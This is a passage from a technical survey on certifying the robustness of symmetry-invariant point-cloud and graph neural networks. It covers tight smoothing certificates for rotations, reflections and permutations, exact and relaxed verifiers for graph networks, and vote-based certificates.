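where Δ̄ moves every point by the average displacement. This is exactly the orbit-based certificate, so that certificate is already the best possible one for translation. The reason is that the opponent's flat boundary happens to be translation-invariant. Suppose an attacker moves two points on a line by 0.3 and −0.3. The flat boundary at right angles to this perturbation depends only on the difference between the two positions, and a translation does not change that difference.

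A flat boundary is never rotation-invariant. In the plane, a half turn sends Z to −Z and so moves some inputs from one side to the other. In space, a half turn about a suitable axis does the same. The converse of the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the flat boundary is the opponent's only optimal choice, apart from changes that have probability zero, so a rotation-invariant opponent must do worse. Schuchardt and Günnemann conclude that the tight certificate gives a strictly higher bound than the orbit-based one for every perturbation that isn't a pure rotation and every p strictly between 0 and 1. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be negligible.

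### Computing the certificate for rotations

In the plane, the integral over all angles equals, up to a constant,

I₀( √(⟨Z, X⟩² + ⟨Z, X⊥⟩²) / σ² )

where X⊥ is X after a quarter turn and I₀ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that increases with its argument. The test compares this value for X with the same value for X′, so it uses four inner products. Each is a linear function of the Gaussian matrix Z, so together they follow a four-dimensional Gaussian distribution, however many points the cloud has. We can sample the four numbers directly, without running the network.

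The procedure first computes a lower confidence bound on p from the network's votes, then a lower bound on κ from simulated inner products around X, and finally a lower bound on the probability of y from simulated inner products around X′. With 10,000 simulated samples for each of the last two steps, this took 0.05 seconds. Schuchardt and Günnemann allow the three bounds error rates of α, α/2 and α/3. These add up to 1.83α, so for α = 0.001 the guaranteed confidence is about 99.8%, slightly below the 99.9% they state.

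In three dimensions, a rotation has three angles. One of the three integrals again gives the Bessel function, but the other two have no known formula and need numerical integration, which raised the time per certificate to 6.3 seconds. The integrand depends on nine inner products for each cloud, 18 in total. (The derivation for rotation alone uses only 16, apparently by mistake, while the one for combined rotation and translation uses all 18.) If the network is also invariant to translation, it is enough to centre X and X′ before applying the rotation certificate.

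The tight certificate for rotations does not reduce to a single radius, so one has to evaluate it for a particular perturbed cloud or a particular kind of attack. In the plane, the bound depends on the norm of the cloud, the norm of the perturbation and two numbers that describe the perturbation's direction relative to the cloud.

### Large gains for tiny clouds

Schuchardt and Günnemann first explored these four parameters without a network. In one test, the attacker scales the cloud up or down. Scaling involves no rotation, so the orbit-based certificate is no better than the ordinary one. With p = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and a cloud of norm 0.01, the orbit-based certificate covered perturbations up to about 0.4, while the tight certificate covered them up to 0.73.

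The second number comes from a short calculation. A cloud of norm 0.01 is so small relative to this noise that its noisy copies are almost equally likely in every orientation. The test then depends only on the length of a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. Around the clean cloud, this length is below 1.79σ with probability 80%. A perturbation of size 1.46σ, which is 0.73 for σ = 0.5, lowers that probability to 50%. The example is extreme because the perturbation enlarges the cloud 74-fold.

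In further tests, they varied the perturbation's direction over a 100 by 100 grid. When the cloud's norm was a hundredth of σ and the perturbation was no larger than σ, the tight certificate was better than the ordinary one in every direction. When the norm was ten times σ, it was better only for perturbations close to pure rotations, which the orbit-based certificate also handles.

### No gain on digits and objects

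To test on real data, Schuchardt and Günnemann converted the MNIST digits into clouds of 1,024 points in the plane and used the three-dimensional objects of ModelNet40. They merged the digits 6 and 9 into one class. To make PointNet and DGCNN invariant, they centred each cloud, rotated it so that its main directions of spread lined up with the axes, and averaged the network's outputs over the poses that this alignment left possible. A third network used an attention layer to combine the poses.

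In the main test, with noise level σ = 0.1, they added a random perturbation of norm 0.1 to each cloud and then rotated it by up to 10 degrees. The ordinary certificate covered almost no samples once the angle reached 2 degrees, because such a rotation moves an average MNIST cloud by about 0.37, and the largest distance it can certify with 10,000 votes at this noise level is 0.32. The angle had almost no effect on the orbit-based and tight certificates, but the tight certificate covered no sample that the other two missed. Further tests with other noise levels, larger perturbations and angles up to 90 degrees showed the same pattern, as did scaling attacks on MNIST.

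Adding translation invariance helped more than making the certificate tight. In the scaling attacks with σ = 0.2, the certificates for rotation alone covered no perturbation above about 0.62. Certificates that also included translation still covered some perturbations at 0.8, because part of the perturbation is then treated as a translation, which doesn't affect the model's output.

The tight certificate did not help because the noise was small compared with the point clouds. The average norm was 10.67 for MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40, while the smoothed networks classified at least half of the inputs correctly only when σ was 0.25 or less. As a cloud rotates, its coordinate matrix moves along a curve that bends less as the cloud's norm increases. When the norm is more than 40 times σ, the part of the curve within reach of the noise is nearly straight. Rotation invariance then acts like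 translation invariance along a line, for which the orbit-based certificate is already tight.

This explanation is specific to rotations. The certificate in these tests was also tight only relative to rotation and translation invariance, but the networks had further symmetries. All three were invariant to the order of the points, and PointNet and DGCNN were also invariant to reflections because the averaged poses included mirror images. The tests therefore do not show how much a certificate that used every known symmetry would gain.

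### Reflections

Schuchardt and Günnemann leave tight certificates for reflections and permutations to future work, although they think their method could extend to these groups. They do not treat graph isomorphism. Their proof describes each group by continuous parameters such as angles, which a finite group doesn't have. We know of no later paper that fills these gaps, so the derivations below are our own.

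Finite groups are actually easier. Let G be a finite group whose members preserve distances, and let μ_X be the density of the noise around X. Define the averaged density

m_X(Z) = (1/|G|) × Σ μ_X(g·Z), summed over all g in G

An invariant classifier gives Z and g·Z the same label, and g preserves volumes, so the probability of y is the same under m_X as under μ_X. We can therefore replace the noise densities around X and X′ with their averages, m_X and m_X′, and let the opponent choose any classifier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the opponent's best choice assigns y where m_X′(Z)/m_X(Z) ≤ κ. This rule is itself invariant, because transforming Z only reorders the terms of each sum, so it is also the worst invariant classifier.

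For reflections in a fixed mirror, G contains only the identity and the reflection F. Up to a constant factor, the ratio is

[ exp(⟨Z, X′⟩/σ²) + exp(⟨Z, FX′⟩/σ²) ] / [ exp(⟨Z, X⟩/σ²) + exp(⟨Z, FX⟩/σ²) ]

It contains four inner products, so the four-dimensional sampling used for rotations in the plane also works here, without a Bessel function. Adding the rotation integral for the cloud to the one for its mirror image covers all rotations and reflections in space.

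The argument also shows when a tight certificate can help. Let Δ be the difference that remains after aligning X′ with X as closely as the group allows. If every member of G leaves Δ unchanged, the flat boundary perpendicular to Δ is invariant and the orbit-based certificate is already tight. For any other perturbation, the tight bound is strictly higher. A reflection leaves Δ unchanged if all points move parallel to the mirror, so only movement towards or away from the mirror can produce a gain.

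The one-number example is a reflection in which 0 is the mirror. The table repeats it for other positions, with σ = 1 and p = 0.8 as before. It shows the lowest possible probability of y after a change of size 1:

| Clean value | Perturbed value | Ordinary and orbit-based bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
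| 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The gain is large when the clean or the perturbed value lies on the mirror, because the noise around that value then overlaps completely with the noise around its mirror image. Two or three standard deviations from the mirror, the two noise distributions barely overlap, and the symmetry makes almost no difference.

### Permutations and permanents

Swapping two numbers is also a reflection, because their sum stays the same and their scaled difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2 changes sign. Suppose both numbers are 0, σ = 1 and p = 0.8. If an attacker moves them to 0.71 and −0.71, the scaled difference changes from 0 to 1, and the tight bound is 0.60. If the attacker instead moves both to 0.71, the perturbation has the same size but the scaled difference stays at 0, and the tight bound is only 0.44.

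For N points, a perturbation is unchanged by every reordering only if it moves all points by the same vector. Once the points are matched up, the tight certificate for permutation invariance therefore improves on the orbit-based one for every perturbation except a shift of the whole cloud. Because of this exception, the radius that holds in every direction stays at σΦ⁻¹(p). Enlarging that radius would require combining permutation invariance with translation invariance, which makes the shift harmless.

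Computing the certificate requires the sum of exp(⟨PZ, X⟩/σ²) over all N! permutation matrices P. Let z_i and x_j be the i-th point of Z and the j-th point of X. Each term is a product of N factors, one for each pair of matched points, so the sum is the permanent of the N × N matrix with entries

M_ij = exp( z_i · x_j / σ² )

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of the products over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc, whereas the determinant is ad − bc. The worst classifier compares the permanent for X′ with the permanent for X.

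That one sign makes permanents much harder to compute than determinants. The best-known exact method, Ryser's algorithm, takes on the order of N × 2ᴺ steps, according to *Approximating permanents and hafnians* (2016), or about 20 million steps for 20 points and 10³¹¹ for 1,024 points. Valiant proved that computing permanents exactly is #P-complete even for matrices of zeros and ones. A fast method could therefore also count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and researchers generally don't expect such a method to exist.

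Permanents are easier to approximate than to compute exactly. Since all entries are positive here, a randomized algorithm by Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda can approximate the permanent as closely as desired in polynomial time. For matrices of zeros and ones, *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent* (2026) reduces the running time to roughly N³ steps, and its method extends to other nonnegative matrices. If it were equally fast on those, each permanent for 1,024 points would take about a billion steps. Testing one perturbed cloud with 20,000 noisy samples requires 40,000 permanents, or about 4 × 10¹³ steps, ignoring constant factors.

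Deterministic methods are less accurate. Dong and Jain (2026), in *A deterministic (1+ε)ⁿ approximation for the permanent of a nonnegative matrix*, guarantee an error factor of at most (1 + ε)ᴺ for any fixed ε. With ε = 0.01 and 1,024 points, this bound permits an error factor of about 27,000. At the edge of the certified radius for p = 0.8, the likelihood ratio without averaging typically varies by a factor of only about 2.3, so errors that large would hide the variation the test relies on. *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time* (2026) lowers the bound to a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. Finding a fast deterministic method that can be made as accurate as desired remains an open problem.

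Better deterministic methods exist if all entries of M lie between a fixed positive number and 1. Rescaling the rows and columns of M brings the entries into this range by turning them into exp(−‖z_i − x_j‖²/2σ²). But the known running-time bounds depend on the smallest entry, and two points at distance 2 with σ = 0.25 give an entry of about 10⁻¹⁴. These methods are therefore promising only when the noise is about as large as the point cloud.

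### Hard in general, but perhaps not here

General permanents are hard to compute, but that does not prove that these ones are, because the entries of M come from points in two or three dimensions and cannot take arbitrary values. A hardness proof would have to work within that restriction. Some cases are easy to compute. If the points of X occupy only two positions, each row of M contains only two different values, and multiplying out N simple polynomials gives the permanent in about N² steps.

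Approximation also requires some care, because a rule based on inaccurate permanents may not be the opponent's best one. The probability computed from it can then be too high, which would make the certificate invalid. A different form of the bound avoids this. Let L(Z) be the ratio m_X′(Z)/m_X(Z). For any κ ≥ 0, the probability of y around X′ is at least

κp − E[ max(κ − L(Z), 0) ]

where the average E is over noisy copies of the clean cloud. With the best κ, this equals the tight bound. Replacing L with something smaller can only lower the result, so it is safe to use a lower bound on the permanent for X′ and an upper bound on the one for X.

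Averaging over only some of the permutations takes less computation. Suppose we divide 1,024 points into 128 groups of eight neighbours and average only over reorderings within the groups. The sum becomes a product of 128 permanents of 8×8 matrices, which Ryser's algorithm can compute exactly in about 260,000 steps in total. The certificate is still valid, but it may not be tight, because the opponent has more freedom than a fully permutation-invariant classifier would allow.

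Nearby points are also the most likely to produce a gain, because the noise can easily exchange them. On a sphere of radius 1, 1,024 evenly spread points are about 0.1 apart, while the noise in the point-cloud experiments had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.25 in each coordinate. The noise is small compared with the whole cloud, which is why the rotation certificate gained nothing, but it is not small compared with the distances between neighbours. The gain should be largest for attacks that move neighbouring points in different directions, and small for smooth deformations that move them together. Only an experiment could show whether the gain matters in practice.

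### Relabelled graphs

The averaging argument also works for graphs with random edge flips, with sums over possible graphs in place of integrals. For a noisy graph with adjacency matrix B, the averaged probability is

m_A(B) = (1/N!) × Σ μ_A(PBPᵀ), summed over all permutation matrices P

where μ_A(B) is the probability that the noise turns A into B. This sum does not reduce to a permanent, because whether an edge matches depends on where both of its nodes go.

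A graph on three nodes is small enough to work out by hand. The clean graph has no edges, the noise flips each of the three possible edges with probability 0.2, and the attacker adds one edge. Up to relabelling, a graph on three nodes is determined by its number of edges, so an isomorphism-invariant classifier without node features can use only that number:

| Edges in the noisy copy | From the clean graph | From the attacked graph |
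|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

Suppose y has probability 80% on the clean graph. An unrestricted opponent assigns y to exactly the noisy graphs that lack the added edge. These make up 80% of the noisy copies of the clean graph but 20% of those of the attacked graph, so the probability of y falls to 20%. The orbit-based certificate gives the same bound, since relabelling the nodes can't turn a graph with one edge into a graph with none.

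A permutation-invariant classifier cannot distinguish the added edge from any other edge. The worst-case invariant classifier therefore denies label y to all noisy graphs with two or three edges and to a random quarter of those with one edge. These make up the allowed 20% of noisy copies of the clean graph, but only 44% of noisy copies of the attacked graph. The other 56% still receive y, which is a majority, so the prediction is certified.

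The gain is so large because the nodes of an empty graph are interchangeable. Node features can eliminate this gain. If every node has different features and the noise changes only the edges, only one numbering of a noisy graph is consistent with the clean features. The averaged test then reduces to the ordinary one, and isomorphism invariance adds nothing beyond the orbit theorem. Cora-ML is probably close to this case, since most of its papers have a unique combination of words.

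In molecules, many atoms share the same features, so there is more to gain. If the only feature is the chemical element and the noise leaves it unchanged, the sum only needs relabellings that exchange atoms of the same element. For benzene, with six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, this leaves 6! × 6! = 518,400 relabellings out of 12!, or about 479 million. A computer can sum that many terms exactly, but larger molecules would need an approximation or a smaller set of relabellings.

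## Deterministic analysis of particular set and graph networks

A deterministic verifier needs a valid rule for every kind of layer, and the rules for image networks do not cover everything in a point-cloud or graph network. Pooling over a thousand points is somewhat difficult to handle, and uncertain edges are harder because the edges determine which numbers the network adds up.

### Bounds, relaxations and exact search

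Interval propagation ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose an input t lies between −1 and 1, a ReLU unit computes r = max(t, 0), and the next neuron computes r − t. The true range of r − t is 0 to 1, but interval propagation treats r (0 to 1) and t (−1 to 1) as independent and gives −1 to 2.

A linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence by enclosing r between straight lines:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ t,  r ≤ (t + 1)/2

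These lines form a triangle around the ReLU curve. The second gives r − t ≥ 0 and the third gives r − t ≤ (1 − t)/2 ≤ 1, so the bounds match the true range of r − t, [0, 1]. Each triangle also contains values that the neuron cannot produce, and in a deep network these errors add up.

An exact verifier removes these false values with a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ t,  r ≤ z,  r ≤ t + 1 − z

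The constraints force r = t when z = 1 and r = 0 when z = 0. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The verifier adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one, then runs a solver. Any solution is an attack, and if there is none, the prediction is proved stable.

If z may take fractional values, the four constraints describe the triangle again. Solvers save time by first solving this fractional problem, which is easy, and stopping if it has no solution. Otherwise they try z = 0 and z = 1 separately, so in the worst case each undecided neuron doubles the work. The constraints contain the neuron's lower and upper bounds (here −1 and 1), so tighter bounds make the search faster.

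### Max pooling in PointNet

If the points can move independently, PointNet's max pooling doesn't widen the intervals. When a feature is uncertain by ±0.01 at each of 1,024 points, its maximum is also uncertain by ±0.01, whereas its sum would be uncertain by ±10.24.

In a rotation, the points move together, and the verifier has to track how each feature depends on the angle. A lower bound on the maximum is easy to find, because the maximum is at least as large as any one point's feature. An upper bound has to be at least as large as the feature of every point that could attain the maximum. If two points have features t and 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1, the best straight line above both is the constant 1, which doesn't depend on t, while the true maximum falls to 0.5 at t = 0.5. With more points, more of them could attain the maximum, which is consistent with DeepG3D's steep loss of certified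 accuracy on larger point clouds.

3DCertify, from the same paper as DeepG3D (Lorenz et al., 2021), was the first verifier for point-cloud networks. It uses a more precise relaxation of the pooling layer, which raised the share of point clouds certified by up to 15.6%. Its best-known result is certifying 95.7% of point clouds against rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. This figure is higher than the certified accuracies in the earlier comparison with TPC, probably because it excludes objects that the network misclassifies.

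3DCertify could not handle the subnetwork that PointNet uses to bring each cloud into a standard pose. This subnetwork computes a matrix from the cloud and multiplies the cloud by it, so both factors are uncertain. 3DVerifier, which Mu, Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2022, bounds such products above and below by linear functions. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, then x(y − 2) and x(3 − y) cannot be negative, so xy lies between 2x and 3x. Mu and colleagues reported tighter bounds than earlier verifiers and, on large networks, running times that were orders of magnitude shorter.

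### Why edges are harder than features

A graph convolutional network, or GCN, computes each layer as

H′ = ReLU(ÂHW + b)

where H contains the node features, W and b are learned, and Â is the adjacency matrix with each edge weighted according to the number of neighbours. If the attacker can change only the features, Â is constant. Each layer is then a linear function followed by ReLU units, as in an image network.

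If the attacker can change edges, Â is uncertain, and so is H in every layer after the first. The verifier must then bound the product of an uncertain edge weight and an uncertain feature, like the product of x and y above. The same edge also appears in every layer, so a verifier that treats the layers separately allows for impossible attacks that delete an edge in the first layer and keep it in the second. Deleting one of a node's edges also changes the weights of its other edges.

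In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann began with the easier case and certified GCNs against changes to binary features, such as the words in a paper's abstract. They let the features take fractional values and replaced each ReLU with its triangle relaxation, which gives a linear program for the smallest lead of the predicted class over a rival. Any admissible choice of variables in the program's dual gives a valid lower bound on that lead, so the verifier can use a simple choice without solving the problem fully. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, the result is always at least as strong as that of interval propagation.

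In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann extended their work to edge deletions. The problem is bilinear because it contains products of edges and features. They solved it by repeatedly splitting the range of possible values, because linear bounds on a product are tighter over smaller ranges.

### Edge attacks on simpler networks

Some graph networks avoid repeated products. APPNP first computes class scores for each node from that node's own features. It then averages these scores over the graph, using weights from a random walk that repeatedly restarts at the target node, as in personalised PageRank. The edges affect only the walk, and no ReLU follows the averaging.

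For such models, Bojchevski and Günnemann showed in 2019 that an attacker's best strategy is to steer the walk towards nodes whose scores favour another class. They found the worst graph by policy iteration, which alternates between two steps:

1. For the current graph, compute the average score that a walk from each node collects.
2. At each node, change the outgoing edges so that they lead to the worst reachable neighbours, within that node's budget.

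The procedure stops when no change makes the outcome worse. If each node has a separate budget, it efficiently finds the exact worst case for both added and deleted edges. A total budget for the whole graph links the choices at different nodes and makes the exact problem hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann used a relaxation.

Also in 2020, Jin and colleagues certified classifiers of whole graphs against added and deleted edges. Their network has one graph convolution, a linear layer and an average over the nodes. Each node's contribution depends only on its own row of the adjacency matrix, so the verifier can find the worst change to each row separately. But an undirected edge has entries in two rows, and the separate solutions may change one entry but not the other. Jin and colleagues added a penalty for such mismatches, and any setting of the penalty gives a valid bound. The method does not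 extend directly to deeper networks, where a node's output also depends on other rows.

### Exact verifiers for message passing

In 2024, Hojny and colleagues encoded message-passing networks with sum aggregation as mixed-integer programs, with a binary variable for each edge that may change. They used the attacker's budget to tighten the bounds on the sums. For example, if a node has five neighbours with values 1 to 5 and the attacker can delete two edges, the lower bound on the sum is 0 when the budget is ignored. With the budget, the bound rises to 6, because the worst choice is to delete the edges to the neighbours with values 4 and 5. Their tool, SCIP-MPNN, can also recompute these bounds during the search as the solver decides which edges exist.

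*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduced GNNev, which also supports maximum and mean aggregation. The attacker's budget affects the bounds for these aggregations too. In one of the paper's examples, a node has a fixed neighbour with a value between 0 and 1 and two removable neighbours with ranges 2 to 3 and 3 to 5. The attacker could also add a neighbour with range −3 to 4 or one with range −2 to 2, but can make only one change. A method that ignores the budget gives a lower bound of −1.67 for the mean and −3 for the maximum. The true lower bound for the mean is 0.5, when the attacker adds the neighbour with range −3 to 4, and the true lower bound for the maximum is 2, when the attacker deletes the neighbour with range 3 to 5.

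GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within their bounds. If no attack exists under these looser constraints, the prediction is robust and the search ends. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and reuses the work already done. Starting with the last layer helps because the number of relevant nodes usually grows quickly with each step away from the target.

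Liu and colleagues compared GNNev and SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with sum aggregation under edge deletions, with a limit of 300 seconds per case. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, GNNev averaged 5.1 seconds per node and SCIP-MPNN 13.8 when at most one edge could be deleted. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein graphs with about 33 nodes each, GNNev settled all 600 cases and SCIP-MPNN settled 572 with the same deletion limit. With up to five deletions, GNNev settled 152 and SCIP-MPNN 35. Predictions for whole graphs are harder to verify than predictions for single nodes because every node affects the output.

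GNNev also ran on samples of 1,000 nodes from two fraud datasets, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. The samples included only correctly classified nodes with at most 200 nodes within three steps. In the Amazon network with mean aggregation, changing the recorded username length to some value from 1 to 10 could change the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes. GNNev can also verify robustness to added edges, but the tests with node classifiers allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node. A graph the size of Cora has about 7.3 million possible directed edges, so these tests provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who can choose freely among them.

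### A search without a general solver

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaced the general solver with two quick checks. The paper's tool, RobLight, first marks as undecided every edge that the attacker may change. It then tests whether the prediction has already changed on the graph closest to the original, and computes bounds to test whether any remaining graph could change it. If neither check settles the case, RobLight picks an undecided edge near the target and repeats the checks, once with the edge changed and once with it unchanged.

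RobLight also tightens the bounds by multiplying features by the learned weights before adding up the neighbours. Suppose a removable neighbour has features (1, 1) and the next layer subtracts the second feature from the first. The neighbour contributes 0 whether or not its edge exists. If the verifier bounds the two features separately, each lies between 0 and 1, so their difference can range from −1 to 1. This reordering does not work for maximum aggregation, on which RobLight was slowest.

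The tests used four-layer networks and budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions for every node in Cora, or 10,832 cases. With sum aggregation, RobLight settled 10,826 cases, averaging 0.22 seconds each, while GNNev settled 8,122, averaging 23.3 seconds each. According to Liu and colleagues, GNNev's one remaining advantage is that verifiers based on mixed-integer programming can produce a record of the proof for an independent program to check, which RobLight cannot do.

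RobLight is fast enough to find the exact number of deletions that a prediction withstands. The table shows how many of Cora's 2,708 nodes change class after a given number of deletions:

| Fewest deletions that change the class | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 529 | 535 |
| 2 | 349 | 330 | 356 |
| 3 | 172 | 178 | 212 |
| 4 or more | 143 | 133 | 181 |
| No number is enough | 1,447 | 1,520 | 1,422 |
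| Not settled in 600 seconds | 17 | 18 | 2 |

For smoothed graph classifiers, it was unclear whether small certified radii came from fragile predictions or loose bounds. These exact results show that many predictions are fragile, at least for ordinary networks. With sum aggregation, deleting edges can change the class of 1,244 nodes, and one or two deletions are enough for three quarters of them. No deletion changes the class of another large group of nodes, but some of these probably have no edges to delete, since Cora averages only two incoming edges per node.

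GNNev found that only six of the predictions for the 188 compounds in MUTAG were robust to the deletion of a single edge. Smoothing certified a high share of the same compounds, but for a different classifier that bases its votes on heavily altered molecules. Many of the attacks on MUTAG create chemically invalid structures, so those attacks would matter only if a system accepted such inputs.

### Uncertain measurements on a fixed graph

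In some applications, the graph is known and only the measurements on it are uncertain. NNV3, a general verification tool by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, handles this case with a representation called GraphStar. It describes a set of inputs as a centre c plus a combination of directions v₁, …, v_m:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

The coefficients α must satisfy linear inequalities. A linear layer transforms the centre and the directions but not the coefficients, so all features that depend on the same coefficient remain linked. Message passing over fixed edges is linear, so GraphStar computes it exactly and has to approximate only the ReLU units.

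Tumlin and colleagues tested three kinds of graph network that predict voltages in a standard 24-node model of a power grid. One of them, GINE, also reads edge features, which could describe a power line's properties. GINE adds these to the node features instead of multiplying them, so uncertain edge features do not create the products that make uncertain edges difficult to analyze. GraphStar does not cover attacks that add or remove lines.

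### Different costs for different edits

The earlier certificates for GCNs and APPNP count every permitted change equally. Schuchardt and colleagues extended five of them to graph edit distance with separate costs for insertions and deletions. Most of the extensions require solving a knapsack problem, which here means choosing the changes that do the most total damage to a bound inside the network while staying within a budget.

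Suppose a neuron's input is 10.5 and must stay positive. Adding one of two words to a paper's abstract would lower it by 6 or 5, and deleting one of two others would lower it by 3 or 1. The attacker has a budget of 5 units, and each insertion uses 3 units while each deletion uses 1. The attacker does best by making the first insertion and both deletions, which lowers the input by 10. The input is then 0.5, so the bound holds. If every change used 1 unit, the attacker could make all four changes and lower the input by 15.

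With only two costs, dynamic programming can solve the problem exactly. It finds the best value for every combination of insertions and deletions at each node, then combines the nodes one at a time while tracking the total cost. A faster method takes the changes that do the most damage per unit of cost first and can include a fraction of the last one. In the example, it takes the better deletion, the better insertion and a third of the other insertion, totaling about 10.67. This overstates the possible damage, so certificates based on it are valid, but here it would fail to prove that the input stays positive.

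The certificate for edge deletions in GCNs does not require solving a knapsack problem. Deletion is the only change allowed, so doubling the weight of each deletion has the same effect as halving the perturbation budget. The orbit theorem extends all five guarantees to relabelled graphs.

In tests on Cora-ML with the 2019 method, raising the cost of adding words increased certified accuracy more than raising the cost of deleting them. Schuchardt and colleagues concluded that the network is less robust to insertions. Unlike in the smoothing experiment, the choice of noise can't explain this. But each abstract contains few of the possible words, so the attacker has many more possible insertions than deletions.

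### One attack against many nodes

A certificate for a single node assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget against that node. If we certify every node separately and count the successes, we allow the attacker to use a different altered graph against each node, even though all predictions come from the same graph.

Suppose 100 nodes have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, each prediction is certified against three changes, and the attacker can make ten. No single certificate covers ten changes. But altering a prediction takes at least four changes in that node's neighbourhood, so the attacker can alter at most two predictions, and at least 98 stay the same.

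Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turned this argument into an integer program for neighbourhoods that may overlap. Let b_m be the number of changes at node m, r the total budget, and p_n the smallest number of changes for which node n has no certificate. The variable t_n is 1 if the attacker may have changed the prediction for node n and 0 otherwise. The program finds the largest possible sum of the t_n under two conditions:

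- For every node n, the changes in its neighbourhood add up to at least p_n × t_n.
- All changes b_m add up to at most r.

For large graphs, the method lets the variables take fractional values. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still valid. In the example, the attacker could then affect up to 2.5 nodes. The true number is whole, so it is at most 2, and at least 98 nodes are still unaffected.

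On a version of Citeseer with 2,110 papers, the average certified number of word deletions rose from 7 to 351. Once the certificates for the individual nodes were available, the calculation took 0.29 seconds, compared with 336 seconds on PubMed, which has 19,717 papers. The method works with any node certificates. With those of Zügner and Günnemann, the average certified number of word additions on Citeseer rose from 17 to 971.

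These averages refer to changes across the whole graph and weight each budget by the share of nodes that remain certified. A budget of 351 deletions is about one for every six papers, and no single paper is certified against 351 deletions from its own abstract. The collective certificate gives only the number of predictions that stay unchanged, not which ones, so it suits applications that depend on overall accuracy better than those that depend on a particular node.

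The method relies on each change affecting only nearby nodes. If the attacker can add edges, any node can become a neighbour of any other, and the advantage over separate certificates disappears. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore excluded added edges from their experiments.

### What no algorithm can decide

All these verifiers start from a given graph and a limited set of changes. The number of altered graphs is finite, so a program could in principle check them all, but this could take very long. For example, there are about 27 trillion ways to add two directed edges to Cora. Lu and colleagues show that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, even for one fixed network.

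In 2023, Sälzer and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide, for every message-passing graph classifier, whether some graph, of any size, makes the classifier produce an output with a specified property. One example is whether any molecule can receive a toxicity score above 0.9. The result requires graphs of unlimited size and sufficiently expressive node features.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that robustness is decidable for node classifiers if the number of neighbours per node is limited. The output of a three-layer network depends only on nodes within three steps of the target. If no node has more than four neighbours, there are at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 of these nodes, so the neighbourhood can have only finitely many shapes. For each shape, the network reduces to a finite set of linear cases. A whole-graph classifier sums over all nodes, so limiting the number of neighbours doesn't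 limit how much of the graph its output depends on.

Later work found other decidable cases. Liu and colleagues describe two 2024 studies, one by Benedikt and colleagues and one by Nunn and colleagues, of networks with binary node features and ReLU units whose output is capped. When the weights of these networks are rational or integer, certain questions about all input graphs are PSPACE-complete, which means they are decidable but probably harder than NP-complete problems.

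### Verifiers make little use of symmetry

Schuchardt and colleagues observed in 2023 that work on the robustness of equivariant networks treats them as ordinary sequences of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions. The later verifiers described here do much the same, and do not use the network's symmetry to reduce the number of altered graphs they analyze.

Deterministic verifiers benefit from symmetry inside a single layer. A sum, mean or maximum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, so a verifier can sort the neighbours' values to find the worst changes. With 40 neighbours and five deletions, sorting avoids checking 658,008 combinations.

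A verifier could also skip altered graphs that are relabelled copies of each other. On the four-node path from earlier, the six possible edge flips produce only four different structures, so a verifier for a graph classifier without node features would need to check only four graphs. The saving grows when many nodes are interchangeable, which makes molecules more promising than citation networks, as with tight certificates.

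In 2023, Zhang, Campos and colleagues applied a related technique to graph design. They used mixed-integer programming to search for molecules that a trained graph network would score highly, and added constraints on node numbering so that the solver would examine fewer renumbered copies of the same molecule. The solver could choose the whole graph, so every renumbering produced a duplicate. When a verifier searches perturbations of a given graph with fixed features, only renumberings that leave the clean graph unchanged produce duplicates, and the verifier would first have to find those renumberings.

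## Certificates from splitting the input and voting

If a classifier takes a vote over separate parts of the input, we can certify its prediction by counting votes. Suppose we divide a point cloud into 100 parts, with each point in exactly one part, and a network classifies each part separately. It labels 70 parts "chair" and 30 parts "table", so the vote returns "chair". An attacker who adds a point alters only the part that receives it, so the other 99 votes cannot change. In the worst case, the altered part switches from "chair" to "table" and the vote becomes 69 to 31.

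After 19 added points, "chair" still wins by at least 51 to 49. After 20, the vote may be tied at 50 to 50, and a fixed rule must break the tie, for example by choosing the label that comes first in a numbered list. If "chair" comes before "table", the certificate covers 20 added points; otherwise it covers 19. The same numbers hold for deleted points. Moving a point can alter two parts, the one it leaves and the one it enters, so the certificate covers only 10 moved points, or 9 if "chair" loses ties.

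In general, if the winner has a votes, a rival has b, and one change alters at most τ parts, the number of changes covered is

⌊(a − b − s) / 2τ⌋

where s is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the smallest result counts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *PointCert* (2023), proved this bound for point clouds, and also proved that nobody can improve it without knowing more about the network.

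The attacker may move each point any distance, so the certificate is useful against a few false points but not against sensor noise, where a tiny error in every point counts as changing every point.

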